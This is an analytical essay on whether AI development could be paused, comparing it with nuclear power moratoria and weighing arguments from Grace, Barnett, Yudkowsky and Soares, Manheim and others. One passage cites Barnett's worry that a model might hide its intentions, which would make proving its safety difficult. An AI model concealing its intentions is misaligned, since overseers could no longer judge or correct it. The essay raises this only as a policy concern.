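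Heninger's list includes atomic gardening, the use of radiation to produce useful mutations in plants, as a technology that nobody developed, but breeders have released thousands of crop varieties that way. One reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* on LessWrong also complained that the list left out failed bans, which the reader thought mostly concerned things that people can make cheaply and in secret. AI has something in common with both the halted technologies and those that survived bans, since training a frontier model takes a huge data centre but copying one takes only a hard drive.

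In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Heninger's colleague Katja Grace (2022) had already argued that restraint is common. She was writing for people who feared AI but dismissed slowing it as extreme or hopeless. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

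Grace also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This shows that a valuable technology can go unused for years. It is weaker evidence that people will give up something they already know is valuable, and investors now believe AI is valuable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also cite nuclear power as evidence that a technology can be halted in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe the United States "essentially destroyed its own nuclear power industry" with onerous rules, and they consider this a mistake. In their view, it would be absurd to use regulation to hold back energy, housing and medicine but not a technology that would kill everyone. To people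 who worry that an AI ban would slow progress too much, they suggest building more nuclear plants.

In *The axis of US decline*, Pethokoukis connects opposition to AI and data centres with opposition to nuclear power. He imagines the benefits of a thousand American reactors and writes that "decline is a choice". Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that Americans made a bad choice about reactors. Both sides believe that public pressure and rules can hold back a profitable technology. They disagree about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify holding it back, and the history of reactors can't settle that.

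### When a temporary halt becomes permanent

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, takes the same history as a warning. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would impose restrictions with no fixed end that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. They might ban it outright, regulate it as strictly as the United States regulates reactors, or announce a short pause and then extend it. His example of the last is Germany, which declared a three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima in 2011 and eventually closed all its nuclear plants.

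Germany is weaker evidence for this than it looks. According to Heninger's case study, an earlier coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already decided to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had reversed that decision only months before the tsunami struck. So the moratorium returned Germany, at a cost of billions of euros a year, to a policy that many of its voters had wanted for years, and was not simply a temporary measure that the country forgot to lift.

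Barnett's other examples are mixed. In 1974, biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, but they soon resumed it under agreed precautions. Bans on human cloning have lasted. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. Barnett nonetheless counts it as having become permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground.

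The biologists could end their pause because they had agreed on how to work safely. Barnett doubts that AI developers could do the same. He thinks a pause could last for decades if it ends only when developers prove that a model is safe, because a model might hide its intentions. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could bring a sudden jump in what AI can do. The longer governments waited, the larger the jump would be, and the more reluctant they might become to allow it. People who feared for their jobs would also have reason to keep the pause.

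In the comments under the essay, one critic expected countries with laxer rules to catch up and force the others to lift the pause. Barnett answered that he had called an indefinite pause only "somewhat plausible", not very likely. Another commenter wanted strong restrictions to last until developers can show that their systems are safe, and so might consider a long pause a success.

An end date in the law would help only a little. Politicians would have to decide again when it arrived, but Germany's moratorium had an end date too. Restarting would be technically easier for AI than for nuclear power, because a paused developer keeps its code and chips, while the owner of a closed reactor eventually dismantles it. Even nuclear halts sometimes end. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015, and in 2025 Belgium repealed a phase-out law from 2003. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison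 2026) describes how demand from AI has led some of the world's largest technology companies to embrace nuclear power in the United States.

Barnett also fears that a ban lasting more than a few decades would require a global police state. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years, so if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms could cancel it sooner. He cites one estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halves every nine months, which would mean a tenfold reduction in two and a half years. Eventually people might train dangerous models on equipment that inspectors wouldn't notice.

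Heninger expects progress in algorithms to slow sharply during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other fields. He also notes that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments would have few firms to watch. The nuclear precedent supports him for as long as training requires a large data centre. It is weak evidence about a time when training is cheap, because power reactors never became something individuals could build. Heninger himself says that most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years.

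### The coal problem again

David Manheim's *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that if a technology stands still, society will too. One of his examples is the antinuclear movement, which unintentionally increased the use of coal. If AI development stopped today, Manheim says, people would still use existing models to spread disinformation and automate jobs, but society would lose the further productivity gains that might have paid for helping people who lost their jobs.

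Manheim says people have to weigh the risks of stopping against the risks of continuing, and that the answer is open to debate. He doesn't conclude that going faster is safer. This is a useful correction to both sides, but somebody still has to do the hard work of estimating the two risks.

A reader who had worked in regulation in both the nuclear and AI industries replied that arguing over whether to speed up or slow down technology is like arguing over whether to have tides. The reader also thought that nuclear power is so safe partly because antinuclear campaigning had led to strict and effective regulation. Manheim pointed out that these statements conflict, because by the reader's account public pressure had "stopped the metaphorical tide". The reader explained that the comment was mainly about a complete pause in innovation, but still doubted that even a slowdown would be practical.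 The American record suggests that at least a slowdown is possible, since the country began almost no new reactors but kept running the ones it had.

### A small temptation, resisted in some countries

Nuclear power may not have been very profitable to begin with. Heninger estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year, or $20 per megawatt-hour, if reactors replaced coal for a fifth of its electricity. Replacing gas would directly save close to zero. Most of the benefits he counts are fewer deaths from air pollution and less climate change, which utilities can't charge for.

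Crooked Timber's *Fifteen years after Fukushima* (2026) calculates that one planned set of small reactors would cost $13 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, and calls nuclear power "a technology of the past". That verdict is too sweeping, given how cheaply China builds reactors, but American utilities had fairly little to gain from resisting the rules. AI developers have much more to gain because they can charge customers for much of what their models do.

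Nuclear power also did not stop worldwide. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors and, according to ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025), has committed to building more despite the disaster at Flamanville. South Korea kept building too, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) says China moved ahead while the West grew more cautious.

Heninger replies that American rules seem to have slowed nuclear research everywhere, since other countries are still building reactor types developed before 1970. He argues that an industry's best research usually happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes research there, it doesn't simply move abroad. His argument has some merit, although the AP1000 and the EPR are much newer designs of an old type. It is less convincing for AI, because DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a Chinese company could come close to the American leaders.

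Opponents of AI rules who warn that American rules would hurt American companies need only point to a stall in one country. People who fear extinction need a precedent for a wider halt. Italy's decision to have no reactors remained in effect even though China had them, but a model that could kill everyone would be just as dangerous if a company built it in another country.

Heninger says it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading, because others can copy the design once it exists. A halt on dangerous AI would therefore have to come before anyone trained the model, since after that a thief would only need to copy the file.

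The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects a treaty on AI because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers. Heninger calls the evidence mixed, since only about ten countries have nuclear weapons and many more could have built them. Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is a respectable record for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but a treaty on AI capable of killing everyone might fail completely if even one country broke it.

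Grace uses a simple game to show that competition doesn't always force rivals to race. A country that builds advanced AI loses one point. If either country builds it, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose ten points. If only one country builds it and there is no disaster, that country takes ten points from its rival. The table gives the first country's average score.

| | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
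|---|---|---|
| Country holds off | 0 | −10 |
| Country builds | −1 | −6 |

Each country does best by copying the other. If the rival holds off, building brings an average loss of one point, and if the rival builds, holding off is worse than building too.

Grace says the numbers are made up, and the result depends on them. With these stakes, a country would build even if its rival held off, as long as the risk of disaster was below 45 percent. But human extinction is surely far worse than losing a race. If the disaster meant losing 1,000 points instead of ten, a country whose rival held off would do better to hold off too at any risk above about 0.9 percent. If the rival was already building, though, the country would still do better to build unless the risk was above 90 percent, assuming that a second builder adds no danger. So even a fairly low risk gives rivals a reason to stop together,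 but each would need to be confident that the other had stopped.

### Unstoppable, yet easily killed

Opponents of AI regulation sometimes say that nobody can stop AI, and sometimes that regulation would stop it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that it can't be stopped. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They say nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydropower did the same job at a similar price. In their view, many countries built nuclear weapons because the weapons had no such substitute, and they expect AI to follow the same pattern.

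In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that they begin with a claim about technology in general and then limit it to technologies that give a decisive advantage. He says their claim can't be disproved, because they can always decide afterwards that an abandoned technology wasn't decisive. That is a fair complaint about their treatment of human cloning, which they set aside because its benefits would take decades to arrive. But their point about substitutes is sound, and it undermines the nuclear analogy. If utilities gave up reactors because coal was nearly as good, that is poor evidence that rules would halt AI, which has no comparable substitute.

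Both claims could be true if one country's rules ruined its own AI companies while AI kept improving elsewhere, or if rules delayed AI everywhere without preventing it. In 2023 Barnett warned of a delay of more than ten years, and in 2025 he and his co-authors still accepted that delay or regulation might be possible.

Anyone who reconciles the claims this way has to give up part of the case against regulation. If AI will arrive anyway, only the deaths it would have prevented during the delay can be blamed on a rule, not all the deaths it might ever prevent. Americans could also use a cure that a foreign AI discovered. The remaining worry is mainly about which country leads and how careful its developers are. This worry is serious, but it supports an agreement among the leading countries as much as it supports having no rules.

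Supporters of AI safety rules can contradict themselves too, if they promise that their rules won't stall AI and then cite nuclear power as proof that rules can stop a technology. They can defend both statements only by saying which rules each one refers to. A requirement to publish a safety framework won't halt AI, but a ban on large training runs might, if the countries that make and buy the most advanced chips enforced it together.
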